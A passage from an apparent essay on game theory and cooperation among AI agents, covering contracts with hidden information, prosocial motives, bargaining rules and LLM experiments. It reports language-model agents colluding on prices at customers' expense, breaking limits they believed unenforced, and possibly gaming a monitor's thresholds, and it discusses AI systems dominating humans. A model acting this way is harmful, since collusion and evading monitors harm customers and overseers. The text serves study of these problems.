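Suppose Bill services Rose's machine and can replace one of its parts at a cost to him of 2. The replacement is worth 3 to Rose if the old part is nearly worn out and 1 if it would have lasted, and the two cases are equally likely. Only Bill can see the old part, so Rose can pay him for a replacement but can't make the payment depend on the old part's condition.

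Replacing a worn part creates a joint gain of 1, and replacing a sound one creates a joint loss of 1. Bill should therefore replace only worn parts, for an average gain of 0.5 per visit. If he is selfish, however, his choice depends only on the payment, which moves money between them without changing their joint gain.

| Bill's motive | Worn part | Sound part | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
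| Selfish, paid less than 2 | Leaves it | Leaves it | 0 |
| Selfish, paid more than 2 | Replaces it | Replaces it | 0 |
| Cares enough about Rose | Replaces it | Leaves it | 0.5 |

In the last row, Bill is a prosocial agent, meaning that he gives the welfare of others some weight of its own when he chooses. Suppose he counts each unit of Rose's payoff as w units of his own. Even without payment, he replaces a worn part if 3w is greater than 2, and a sound one only if w is greater than 2. For any w between 2/3 and 2, he therefore replaces worn parts and leaves sound ones alone, as he should. Above 2, he wastes effort replacing sound parts, so more concern for others is not always better.

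At a payment of exactly 2, selfish Bill neither gains nor loses by replacing a part. He might replace only the worn ones, but he has no reason to. If he cared even slightly about Rose, he would have one, since at that price she gains 1 from a new part when the old one is worn and loses 1 when it is sound.

Payment can therefore make up for weak concern. At a price of 2.2, Bill gains 0.2 from an unnecessary replacement and Rose loses 1.2, so he refrains if w is above 1/6. He still replaces worn parts, because both gain from that.

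### A loss that no common mechanism removes

Huang and colleagues prove a general result about such gaps. They group the states of the world that a contract cannot distinguish, and call a group incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states. Worn and sound parts form such a group. They define a mechanism as any set of payments, fines, restrictions or recommendations that treats all the states in a group alike.

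Their main assumption is that, under every mechanism the parties could use, some states occur with positive probability in which no best outcome is an equilibrium among selfish agents. The proof then takes three steps:

1. In those states, selfish agents in equilibrium end up with less than the best total payoff.
2. In every other state, they get at most the best total payoff.
3. Their average total payoff is therefore below the best possible average.

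The average loss is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any outcome that isn't the best.

The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Whether the assumption is realistic matters more, and Huang and colleagues give two conditions under which it holds in a social dilemma where an agent always does better by defecting.

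Some defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation. An enforcer who sees the same record in both cases must order the same payment, so the contract doesn't change which option is better for the agent, and the agent defects as it would have without one. Penalties also can't exceed what the other party is able to claim. In the cap game, a contract must penalize defection by at least 1. If Bill owns only 0.8 that Rose could claim, no contract can make him cooperate.

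Both conditions are common in practice. But Huang and colleagues accept that the loss can disappear if a contract covers everything that matters or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. They limit their claim to "realistic" mechanisms, though the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* uses the word "common" instead.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The repair example does not quite satisfy the main assumption. Huang and colleagues measure the loss at the best equilibrium available to selfish agents. When the payment is exactly 2, in one equilibrium Bill replaces only worn parts, so the loss by this measure is zero. This exception is fragile, because no fixed payment will match Bill's cost every time if that cost varies slightly from job to job and Rose cannot observe it.

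Economists have also questioned how much gaps in contracts matter. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who cannot describe future circumstances can still write a contract with equally good payoffs, as long as they can forecast the likely payoffs and commit themselves not to renegotiate. Critics doubt that real parties can make such a commitment. The argument also concerns circumstances that are hard to describe, while Rose's difficulty is that she can't see the worn part, even though she could describe it.

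Repeated dealings are a more practical alternative. Suppose Rose finds out after each visit whether the old part was worn, although she still can't prove it to anybody else. She pays 2.2 per replacement and never hires Bill again after an unnecessary one. If Bill is selfish, he gains 0.2 now by cheating but loses the 0.1 per visit he could expect in future from staying honest, since he replaces a part on half of his visits. Honesty is therefore the better choice if the continuation probability δ is at least 2/3. This solution also fails if Rose never finds out whether the part was worn.

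The claim that prosocial agents avoid the loss also holds only under certain conditions. In Huang and colleagues' model, a prosocial agent maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all agents, including itself. With two agents, this is equivalent to setting w to λ/(1 + λ). Bill would replace worn parts without payment only if λ were above 2. He would never replace a sound part without payment, because w stays below 1 however large λ becomes.

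Huang and colleagues prove that if all the agents have a high enough λ, the best outcome is an equilibrium, provided the agents can identify it. If Bill couldn't see the old part either, his concern for Rose wouldn't help, because a replacement would be worth 2 on average, exactly what it costs.

Caring agents can also settle on a worse equilibrium. The two footballers described earlier want only their team to score. If each expects the other to go left, both go left, although they would be slightly more likely to score if both went right. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an AI system can follow a good specification and still contribute to a harmful collective outcome, because that outcome depends on how all the systems and people involved adapt to one another.

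### Experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested five language models in prisoner's dilemmas where each player also chose between high and low effort. A contract could depend on whether a player cooperated but not on its effort. Each model played 30 scenarios five times under each condition, always against a copy of itself.

With the payoffs of the cap game, the researchers' formula gives each player 1.83 if both cooperate with high effort, and 1.5 if both cooperate with low effort. If only one makes a high effort, that player gets 1.58 and the other gets 2. So even under a contract that forces both to cooperate, each player is tempted to make a low effort while the other makes a high one.

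The table shows how often the pair reached the best outcome, in which both cooperate with high effort. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No instruction about whose payoff to maximize | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximize the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

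Under enforced contracts, prosocial instructions improved on selfish ones by about 60 percentage points. When agents could not choose their effort, the gap was only 16 points and could have been due to chance. This fits the theory that contracts work well when they can cover everything that matters.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the measure counts an outcome slightly below the best as a complete failure. When a contract forces both players to cooperate, there is an equilibrium in which one makes a high effort and the other a low one. In the cap game, their total is then 3.58, only 2 per cent below the best total of 3.67. The selfish models lost much more, earning 63 per cent of what the prosocial models earned without a contract. But they cooperated only 82 per cent of the time, so some of their contracts had failed to secure even the behaviour that an enforcer could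 see.

The middle row complicates the contrast between selfish and caring agents. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how the models played simpler games without instructions or contracts, and it was close to zero for all of the five models except GPT-4o. Yet models without an instruction about payoffs usually made the high effort once they had an agreement, even though nobody enforced the agreement and it could not mention effort. They may have a habit of keeping agreements that doesn't depend on concern for the other player. They may also have been following the prompt, since a published example of the prompt tells the model to honour its commitment.

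### Experiments with a shared lake

In the other experiment, five agents fished for up to 12 months from a lake that held at most 100 tons of fish. In one version, the remaining stock doubled each month, so taking 10 tons each was sustainable. In another, the growth rate changed unpredictably. The researchers varied the number of prosocial agents from zero to five.

Across all contract conditions, groups of five prosocial agents caught on average about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish agents and kept the fishery going about four months longer. An unenforced agreement added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts did not increase the catch, and reduced it by 28 tons in the predictable lake.

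The enforced contracts failed mainly because the models set the limits far too low and renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the existing contract was provably wasteful. One sentence would have been enough for a perfect contract on the predictable lake, so these failures show poor drafting, not a limit on what contracts can do. The selfish agents also responded to what they believed about enforcement. Grok 4.1 Fast broke a fixed limit in 51 per cent of cases when the prompt called the limit enforced and in 85 per cent when it called the limit unenforced.

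Each prosocial agent in this experiment was prompted to maximize the group's catch and told that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. A purely instrumental agent with that reward would behave the same way. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of giving agents a common goal, but not how agents behave when they care about others and also have interests of their own.

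### Building moral motives into agents

A prompt is easy to change, so other researchers have tried to train moral motives into the agents themselves. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used simple agents that learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. Each kind of agent received a different reward:

- The selfish agent's reward was its own payoff.
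- The utilitarian agent's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The deontological agent lost 5 whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.
- The kindness agent gained 5 whenever it cooperated.
- The equality agent received more the closer the two players' payoffs were.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents always cooperated with one another. Selfish agents always defected, even against each other, although the future was long enough for a conditional rule such as grim trigger to support cooperation. In this experiment, moral rewards produced cooperation that self-interest could also have supported, but that the selfish agents didn't learn.

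Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi later used moral rewards to fine-tune a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, 2024). This training could make the model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the effect carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were so alike that it is hard to tell whether the model had learned anything more general.

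In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on worked solutions to economic games. One version, *homo economicus*, maximizes its own payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, also considers what would happen if everybody acted as it does. In the usual formula, it gives weight k to the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice, and weight 1 − k to its actual payoff. If Rose cooperates in the cap game, Bill values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3 − 2k, so he cooperates once k is above 1/2. The threshold is the same if she defects, and Bill can meet it without caring about Rose's payoff.

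Lu and colleagues then tested the models outside the games they were trained on. Both the selfish and the moral versions answered that a self-driving car should save the greater number of people, but only the selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family might be the passengers. When two models set prices as competing sellers, prompts that hinted at collusion led every version to charge more than the competitive price. The moral version charged the least and the original GPT-4o the most.

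The pricing result shows that the training changed the model's behaviour outside the original games, but not that the model had learned the formula. A seller that considers only the two sellers' profits, and asks what would happen if both did the same, should favour high prices. The moral version may instead have picked up a broader idea of fairness that includes customers. That may be desirable, but it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict from the utility function its trainers chose.

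### Do prosocial agents survive among selfish ones?

The training that made Tennant and colleagues' agents cooperative also made them easy to exploit. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent exploited its utilitarian, deontological or kindness partner in every run. The deontological agent's rule allowed it to defect against a defector, but the agent received no reward for doing so and never learned to.

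Every payoff in that game was 1 higher than in the cap game. Like unconditional cooperators in the cap game, these moral agents would die out if users copied whatever earned most. The equality agent protected itself by defecting against selfish partners, but in half of its runs against another equality agent, both ended up defecting, which longer training corrected.

Language models can have the same weakness. According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), earlier studies found that ethical constraints encourage language models to cooperate but may also make them easier for selfish agents to exploit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make a prosocial group collapse.

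*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when users copy the agents that earn most. The researchers prompted three language models to write strategies as programs, some selfish and some group-minded. The 512 simulated users then played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to switch to the model and attitude of someone who had earned more. The agents could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated, not who.

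They played three games of 20 rounds each. One was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the collective-risk game, everybody received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common-pool game, players harvested a resource that grew back. In the table, welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best.

| Game | Group-minded share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
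|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group-minded agents did better in small groups partly because they sometimes had no selfish partners. If half the population is group-minded, one in 16 random groups of four contains only group-minded agents, and such groups can earn enough that others copy them. A random group of 64 is almost never entirely group-minded. A player also loses less by contributing to a public good in a small group. It gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64.

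Selection produces different results with different models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the top-earning half of a population survived each generation and advised its successors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those running on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that each model tended to change its strategies in one direction, regardless of which strategies had earned most.

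Too much restraint can hurt a group even when no one exploits it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and mixed groups sharing a resource. Some altruistic groups harvested so little that they starved. Altruistic groups did best where the resource grew slowly, but mixed groups did better where it was plentiful.

The repair example shows how selfish agents can destroy a market that prosocial agents made possible. At a price of 2.2, Rose gains 0.4 per visit from a prosocial repairer, who replaces only worn parts, and loses 0.2 to a selfish one, who replaces everything. If she can't tell them apart, she hires a repairer only if more than a third of them are prosocial. But selfish repairers earn 0.2 per visit and prosocial ones 0.1, so the prosocial share falls. Once it reaches a third, Rose stops hiring, and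 neither she nor the repairers gain anything.

### Protecting agents that care

An agent that cares about others doesn't have to cooperate with everyone. It could help partners that help it and defend itself against the rest, as Gaus's rule-following punishers do. The agents in Tennant and colleagues' early experiments were exploitable partly because their rewards gave them little reason to retaliate. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent able to read its partner's code could also check for a prosocial motive before dealing with that partner, although this is difficult when the motive lies somewhere in a neural network.

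Mechanisms can protect caring agents too. Willis and colleagues' large groups had no reputation, contracts or communication, while in *CoopEval* selection favoured cooperation once the agents had a suitable mechanism. A contract can then remove the large temptations that an enforcer can see, and a modest concern for the partner can deal with the small ones that the enforcer can't. At Rose's price of 2.2, the repairer needs a w of only 1/6.

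A caring agent may also change how its companions behave. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to argue for cooperation and put it in a team with four untrained copies. The team played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against another team, discussing each round before voting. The one trained member raised the cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38 per cent, so most of the effect came from persuasion.

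This is encouraging where the main obstacle is that agents haven't considered the benefits of cooperation, but it helps less against a determined exploiter. Hsing and colleagues removed examples of retaliatory reasoning from the training data and kept those that favoured cooperation whatever the opponent did, so a team persuaded by the trained agent could become an easy target. Agents that can be persuaded by one good argument may also be persuaded by a bad one. Even with the trained member present, 28 votes moved away from cooperation, while 61 moved towards it.

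### Why a developer would install such motives

Whether an agent has prosocial motives depends on whoever builds or instructs it, and that person may have purely instrumental goals. If agents can't detect each other's motives, Bill's and Rose's developers face the cap game themselves, where building a prosocial agent is cooperating and building a selfish one is defecting.

A large developer has a reason to choose differently because its agents often meet their own copies. Suppose a share s of their meetings are with copies and the rest are with outsiders that defect. Agents that always cooperate average 2s and selfish agents average 1, so always cooperating does better than selfishness if s is above one half. An agent that cooperated with its copies and defected against outsiders would average 1 + s, which is better than selfishness whenever s is above zero. But that agent wouldn't have to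 care about anyone, because a rule for recognizing copies, like CliqueBot's, would be enough.

Concern for others is more valuable where no rule covers the case. If Rose could verify that Bill's agent gave her interests some weight, she would pay it 2.2 for repairs she would never order from a selfish one. The developer would earn 0.1 per visit instead of nothing. A developer without moral motives could therefore have a commercial reason to build an agent that has them, but only if customers can tell real concern from an imitation.

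Users could still try to remove the motive with an instruction. Hsing and colleagues tested this in a simulation where agents had to trade food to survive, giving populations of 100 agents the same prompt to exploit others. Agents trained for cooperation completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, and 85 per cent of them avoided starvation. Untrained agents completed 21.6 per cent, and 13 per cent avoided starvation. The training withstood the instruction, but trained agents were grouped only with other trained agents, so none of them met an untrained exploiter.

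## How gains are divided, and who is left out or harmed

Instrumental agents accept a deal when it leaves them better off than they would be without one. Many deals pass this test, including some that give one party nearly all the gains. The test also doesn't count effects on anyone outside the deal. Cooperation can therefore be stable and still fall short of most moral standards.

### Two rules for dividing the gains

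Suppose Bill and Rose each own a computer. Without a deal, Bill gets 30 hours of useful computing a day and Rose gets 10. These amounts are their fallbacks. If they link their machines, they have 100 hours a day to share, although Rose's work can use at most 50. Any split that gives Bill at least 50 hours but less than 90 uses all the time and leaves both better off.

In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. If Bill gets x hours, the product is (x − 30)(90 − x), which is largest at x = 60. Rose gets the other 40 hours, so each gains 30. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions alike, does not depend on the units used to measure payoffs, and yields the same split if unchosen options are removed.

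Gauthier's rule in *Morals by Agreement* is called minimax relative concession. It starts from the most each party could claim without pushing the other below their fallback. Bill can claim 90 hours, but Rose can claim only 50 because she has no use for more. A party's relative concession is the share of this possible gain that it gives up:

- Bill gives up (90 − x)/60.
- Rose gives up (x − 50)/40.

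The rule makes the larger concession as small as possible, which here means making the two equal. At x = 66, both concessions are 0.4, so Bill gets 66 hours and Rose gets 34. She gets less than under Nash's rule because her limit of 50 lowers her claim. The limit doesn't change the result under Nash's rule, since it only removes splits that the rule would not have produced.

The table shows what happens if Bill's fallback changes while the shared total stays at 100.

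| Fallbacks (Bill, Rose) | Nash | Minimax relative concession |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50, 50 | 63.3, 36.7 |
| 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 66, 34 |
| 50, 10 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |

Under Nash's rule, Bill gains 1 hour of the shared time from Rose for every 2 extra hours he could get on his own, even though the partnership produces no more than before. His share depends on how well he could do without her, not on how much either of them needs the time.

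Bill could also gain by damaging Rose's machine. If her fallback fell from 10 to 0, Nash's rule would give him 65 hours. Gauthier excludes from the starting point any advantage Bill got by making Rose worse off, arguing that people have no reason to keep a coerced bargain once the coercion ends. This is a good reason for restraint if Bill needs Rose's willing cooperation later, but a weak one if he can easily keep up the threat.

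### Fairer rules that one party would refuse

*Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games* (Davoust and Rovatsos, 2020) bears on whether instrumental agents could agree to rules that share the gains more fairly. It studies rules that change a game's payoffs through rewards and penalties. The rules may only redistribute what the game produces, and every player must do at least as well as without them.

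Suitable rules for maximizing the total payoff always exist if players can transfer payoffs to one another and know how everyone would otherwise play. In the proof, each player receives what they would otherwise have had, plus an equal share of the increase. In the cap game, both players would otherwise defect and get 1 each. Cooperation raises the total from 2 to 4, so each gets 2.

Other moral aims can be impossible to achieve. Suppose Bill alone chooses between an outcome worth 8 to him and 1 to Rose, and another worth 4 to each. He chooses the first, which also has the higher total. The second is better if the aim is to make the worse-off player as well off as possible, but Bill would have to give up 4. He will refuse any rule that requires this, because Rose has nothing to offer in return. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that every moral aim that ever ranks a smaller total above a larger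 one is impossible to achieve in some game of this kind.

When the players' choices produce less than the highest available total, the rules can give the difference to whoever has least, but the difference may be tiny. Suppose Bill has a third option, worth 8.1 to him and 0.8 to Rose, and would choose it. The highest available total is 9, only 0.1 more than this option produces. Giving Rose that 0.1 raises her payoff to 0.9, while the equal outcome would have given her 4.

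### Moehler's guaranteed minimum

In *Minimal Morality* (2018), Moehler proposes a rule for serious conflicts, the weak principle of universalization, which is meant to protect the weaker party without appealing to shared moral ideals. It lets people pursue their interests in a conflict only if their opponents can start from a minimum standard of living, when the disputed goods allow it, and can satisfy their interests above that level according to their bargaining power. Moehler argues that people without enough to live on will take what they need by force, so peace is stable only if everyone has this minimum.

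Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, doubt that instrumental reasoning leads to this principle. Suppose Bill and Rose dispute 100 hours, each can use as many as they get, and fighting would leave Bill with 30 and Rose with 10. Nash's rule gives Bill 60 and Rose 40. Each needs 20 hours to meet basic needs, so Rose's fallback of 10 is 10 short. On Messina and Wiens's reading, the principle first credits her with 10 hours and then divides the other 90 as if her fallback were 20, so both end up with 50.

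Bill has no instrumental reason to accept this principle. He would lose 10 hours under it, and Rose isn't desperate enough to fight, since Nash's rule already gives her twice what she needs.

If Rose instead needs 45 hours, more than Nash's rule gives her, and Bill still needs only 20, her threat to fight is more believable. But Moehler's principle now credits her with 35 hours and leaves Bill with only 25, when he would get 30 by fighting. Messina and Wiens prove that, in their model, the stronger party prefers fighting to following the principle whenever Nash's rule leaves the weaker party below the minimum.

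This second result depends on how they model the guarantee. They give Rose the missing hours and also raise her fallback when dividing the rest, which arguably counts the same shortfall twice. If the minimum replaces her fallback instead, Bill gets 42.5 hours and Rose gets 57.5, which is better for Bill than fighting. He would do even better by giving her exactly 45 hours and keeping 55. A believable threat can therefore give the stronger party a reason to guarantee a minimum, though not necessarily the one Moehler describes.

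Messina and Wiens's broader objection is harder to answer. They model the conflict as a repeated game in which the parties get peace only if they settle on the same rule. The folk theorem implies that many rules can then be equilibria. If Rose insists on 62.5 hours and Bill expects her to keep insisting, his best reply is to accept 37.5, because fighting would leave him with 30. This split is rational even though Bill's greater strength might make another one easier to settle on.

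To reach a single answer, Moehler assumes that rational agents want two things from a rule. The rule must let them defend their interests as far as their actual strength allows, and it must secure their basic needs before the dispute is settled. Messina and Wiens argue that neither assumption follows from choosing the best means to one's ends. Moehler could defend the assumptions by appealing to fairness or to facts about human beings, but the argument would then no longer rest on instrumental rationality alone.

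Messina and Wiens had to build the formal model themselves, because Moehler uses game theory only informally and warns that it may not capture all of his moral argument. Specifying a bargaining procedure could also narrow the range of possible divisions. For example, when two parties take turns making offers and lose almost nothing by waiting, their agreement approaches Nash's division. But the weaker party's share still depends on what she would get without an agreement.

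### Those who have nothing to offer

Rose gets something in these examples because Bill needs her agreement. If he could take all 100 hours without a fight, his fallback would be 100 and hers would be 0, and there would be no gains left to divide. Even if they were certain to meet again, he would have no reason to leave her any hours if she had nothing to withhold and no way to hurt him.

David Hume described this situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. He gave animals as an example. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority in power had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the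 same position towards Native Americans, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

Critics object that if morality consists, as Gauthier argues, of constraints that benefit everyone who accepts them, it does not protect those whose restraint benefits nobody. Gauthier accepts much of this. In *Morals by Agreement* he says that a morality tied to mutual benefit leaves out animals and people born with severe disabilities.

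One contractarian reply is that other motives can protect the powerless. Hume relied on the feeling of humanity to do this. The reply works for people, who usually have such feelings, but not for an agent without moral motivation.

Another protection for the powerless is that they often have powerful friends. Suppose Ann cares about a creature that Bill could harm, and will stop cooperating with him if he harms it. In the cap game he would then lose 1 in each later round, or an expected total of 4 at a continuation probability of 0.8. He will leave the creature alone if he would gain less than 4 by harming it. The protection lasts only as long as Ann cares about the creature, finds out what Bill does and has something he wants.

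Contractarians can also argue that rules protecting people who can't contribute are a form of insurance. Anyone may become ill or disabled, so even a selfish person could want such rules. This gives strong people a reason to support the rules before they know their future, but less reason to obey them once they feel safe. The argument doesn't extend to animals, because people face no risk of becoming one.

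Moehler, like Hobbes, appeals to natural equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, so nobody can safely ignore anyone else. This is a factual claim about human bodies, and *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, an essay on AI alignment, questions whether it extends to other agents. A few weaker people can together overpower the strongest individual, so people gain power mainly through cooperation. But a large state can conquer a small one and take its resources, and the essay suggests that advanced AI systems could similarly use superior computing power to dominate others directly.

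The essay also argues that people and AI systems have reason to cooperate while people provide something of economic value, such as maintaining data centres. That reason would disappear if the human contribution became too small. The essay compares people in that situation to Native Americans facing European settlers who had little interest in trading with them, and to wild animals today. These comparisons show how exclusion could happen, but not how likely it is. The proposed safeguards include laws that limit any agent's power, and political rights, such as votes, that do not depend on strength or wealth. People would have to establish such institutions while they still had enough power to insist on them.

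Being useful is not enough to protect a weak agent if it cannot refuse to help. Other agents have an instrumental reason to preserve it, but none to treat it well. Among the programs that read one another's code, for example, a reciprocal cooperator exploits an unconditional one, which provides a benefit and never withholds it.

### High prices as a form of cooperation

When sellers cooperate to keep their prices high, they solve a social dilemma among themselves at their customers' expense. Customers can go without the product, but they usually have no part in the sellers' cooperation.

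*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market in which four firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per period. If all charge 2.05, the price that maximizes their combined profit, each earns 0.20, but the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 2 to 24 per cent. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, and each rival's profit falls to 0.08.

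Suppose the rivals answer any price cut by returning permanently to 1.33. By the earlier reasoning about repeated play, this particular cut is not worth making if the continuation probability is at least (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. The firms do not need an explicit agreement as long as they expect a price cut to bring retaliation.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to price in this way. Their agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. They also learned to punish a price cut for several periods and then return to high prices.

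Researchers still dispute how much such results reflect strategy, because programs that explore too few prices can also get stuck at high ones. The programs also needed long and costly training, so firms were less likely to use them in practice. However, Lee cites some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

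### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need training in each market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

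The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should avoid unprofitable actions, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Later tests with GPT-5.2 also produced prices above the competitive level.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such statements affect what an agent does, the researchers went back to early points in the runs and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, which is the gap between the monopoly price and cost. Inserting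 a plan to undercut the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount.

The theory of repeated play predicts that collusion weakens when sellers care less about the future or can't see what their rivals charge. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They varied patience by telling agents to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods.

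| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The results fit the theory well, except for the rise with three sellers. They also show why it is hard to prevent collusion without hindering useful cooperation. A long future and a clear view of what others have done help sellers keep prices high and help Bill and Rose keep trading honestly.

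Having more sellers doesn't always protect customers. In Lee's four-firm market, which ran for 200 periods, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 per cent, and four of a small DeepSeek model captured 24 per cent. Copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which still harmed customers.

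Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices either. Markets that included Gemini, which tended to set the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the same models. Gemini's rivals benefited more than Gemini did because they priced slightly below it and it seldom retaliated. DeepSeek took the largest share of the profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The gains from collusion can therefore be divided unevenly, as in other forms of cooperation. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might divide the gains differently.

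The information an agent sees may matter more than the model it runs on. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, where the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. In this market, most standard learning programs end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices well above cost when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. Prices fell close to cost when the agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 periods.

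In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices the most. The agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99 per cent of their notes when they had full histories and could see its prices, but in 3 to 6 per cent when they had summaries and could not see its prices. An agent that cannot see its rival's price has trouble recognizing either a price cut or an offer to cooperate.

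### Making collusion unprofitable

Existing competition law fits this behaviour poorly because, as Lee notes, it generally requires an agreement, and these agents never make one. Their owners may not intend collusion or even know about it. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, and its reply was no.

A direct prohibition in the prompt might seem an easy solution. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested one in a market where two firms choose how much to produce of two goods. Firms can collude there by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one good. The researchers ran three conditions 90 times each, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in every pairing:

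- In the first, nothing restrained the firms.
- In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion.
- In the third, a separate program watched public market data and punished signs of collusion under published rules.

Penalties in the third condition began with a warning, then rose to fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit. The last resort was temporary exclusion from the market. A firm could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms divided the market.

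| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The written ban on collusion made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. They work like Hobbes's coercive power, by making agents lose more on average from a breach than they gain.

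However, the program still had to act against the firms in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 427 fines. The program and the researchers' scoring also relied on some of the same signs of market division, so the experiment would not detect firms that switched to a form of collusion neither measured. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game the program's fixed thresholds.

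The firms' combined profit fell by 16 per cent under the penalties, partly because of the fines themselves. Instrumental agents accept mediators and contracts because they gain from them, but these firms would have had no reason to accept the penalties voluntarily, so someone acting for the customers has to impose them.

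## Whether today's AI agents cooperate for instrumental reasons

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told language models to maximize their own payoffs. Models that then cooperated to keep a partner or satisfy a contract behaved as instrumental agents would. But a model can make the same choices for other reasons, and telling it to maximize its payoff doesn't remove the motives it acquired in training. To find out why a model cooperates, researchers need situations in which different motives lead to different choices.

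### One act, several motives

While a repeated game continues, Bill may hand over his cap to keep Rose trading or because he cares about her cap collection. If he still hands it over when she can no longer do anything for him, the hope of future trade can't be the reason.

Economists have used this idea to study people. In *Conditional Cooperation*, second movers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma choose what to do if the game will continue and what to do if it will end. Players who cooperate only for future gain should return cooperation only if the game continues, while players who value reciprocity for its own sake should return it either way. In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) had people play a trust game twice. One group knew in advance that they would meet again. The other group did not, so they could not have been generous the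 first time in order to earn better treatment the second time.

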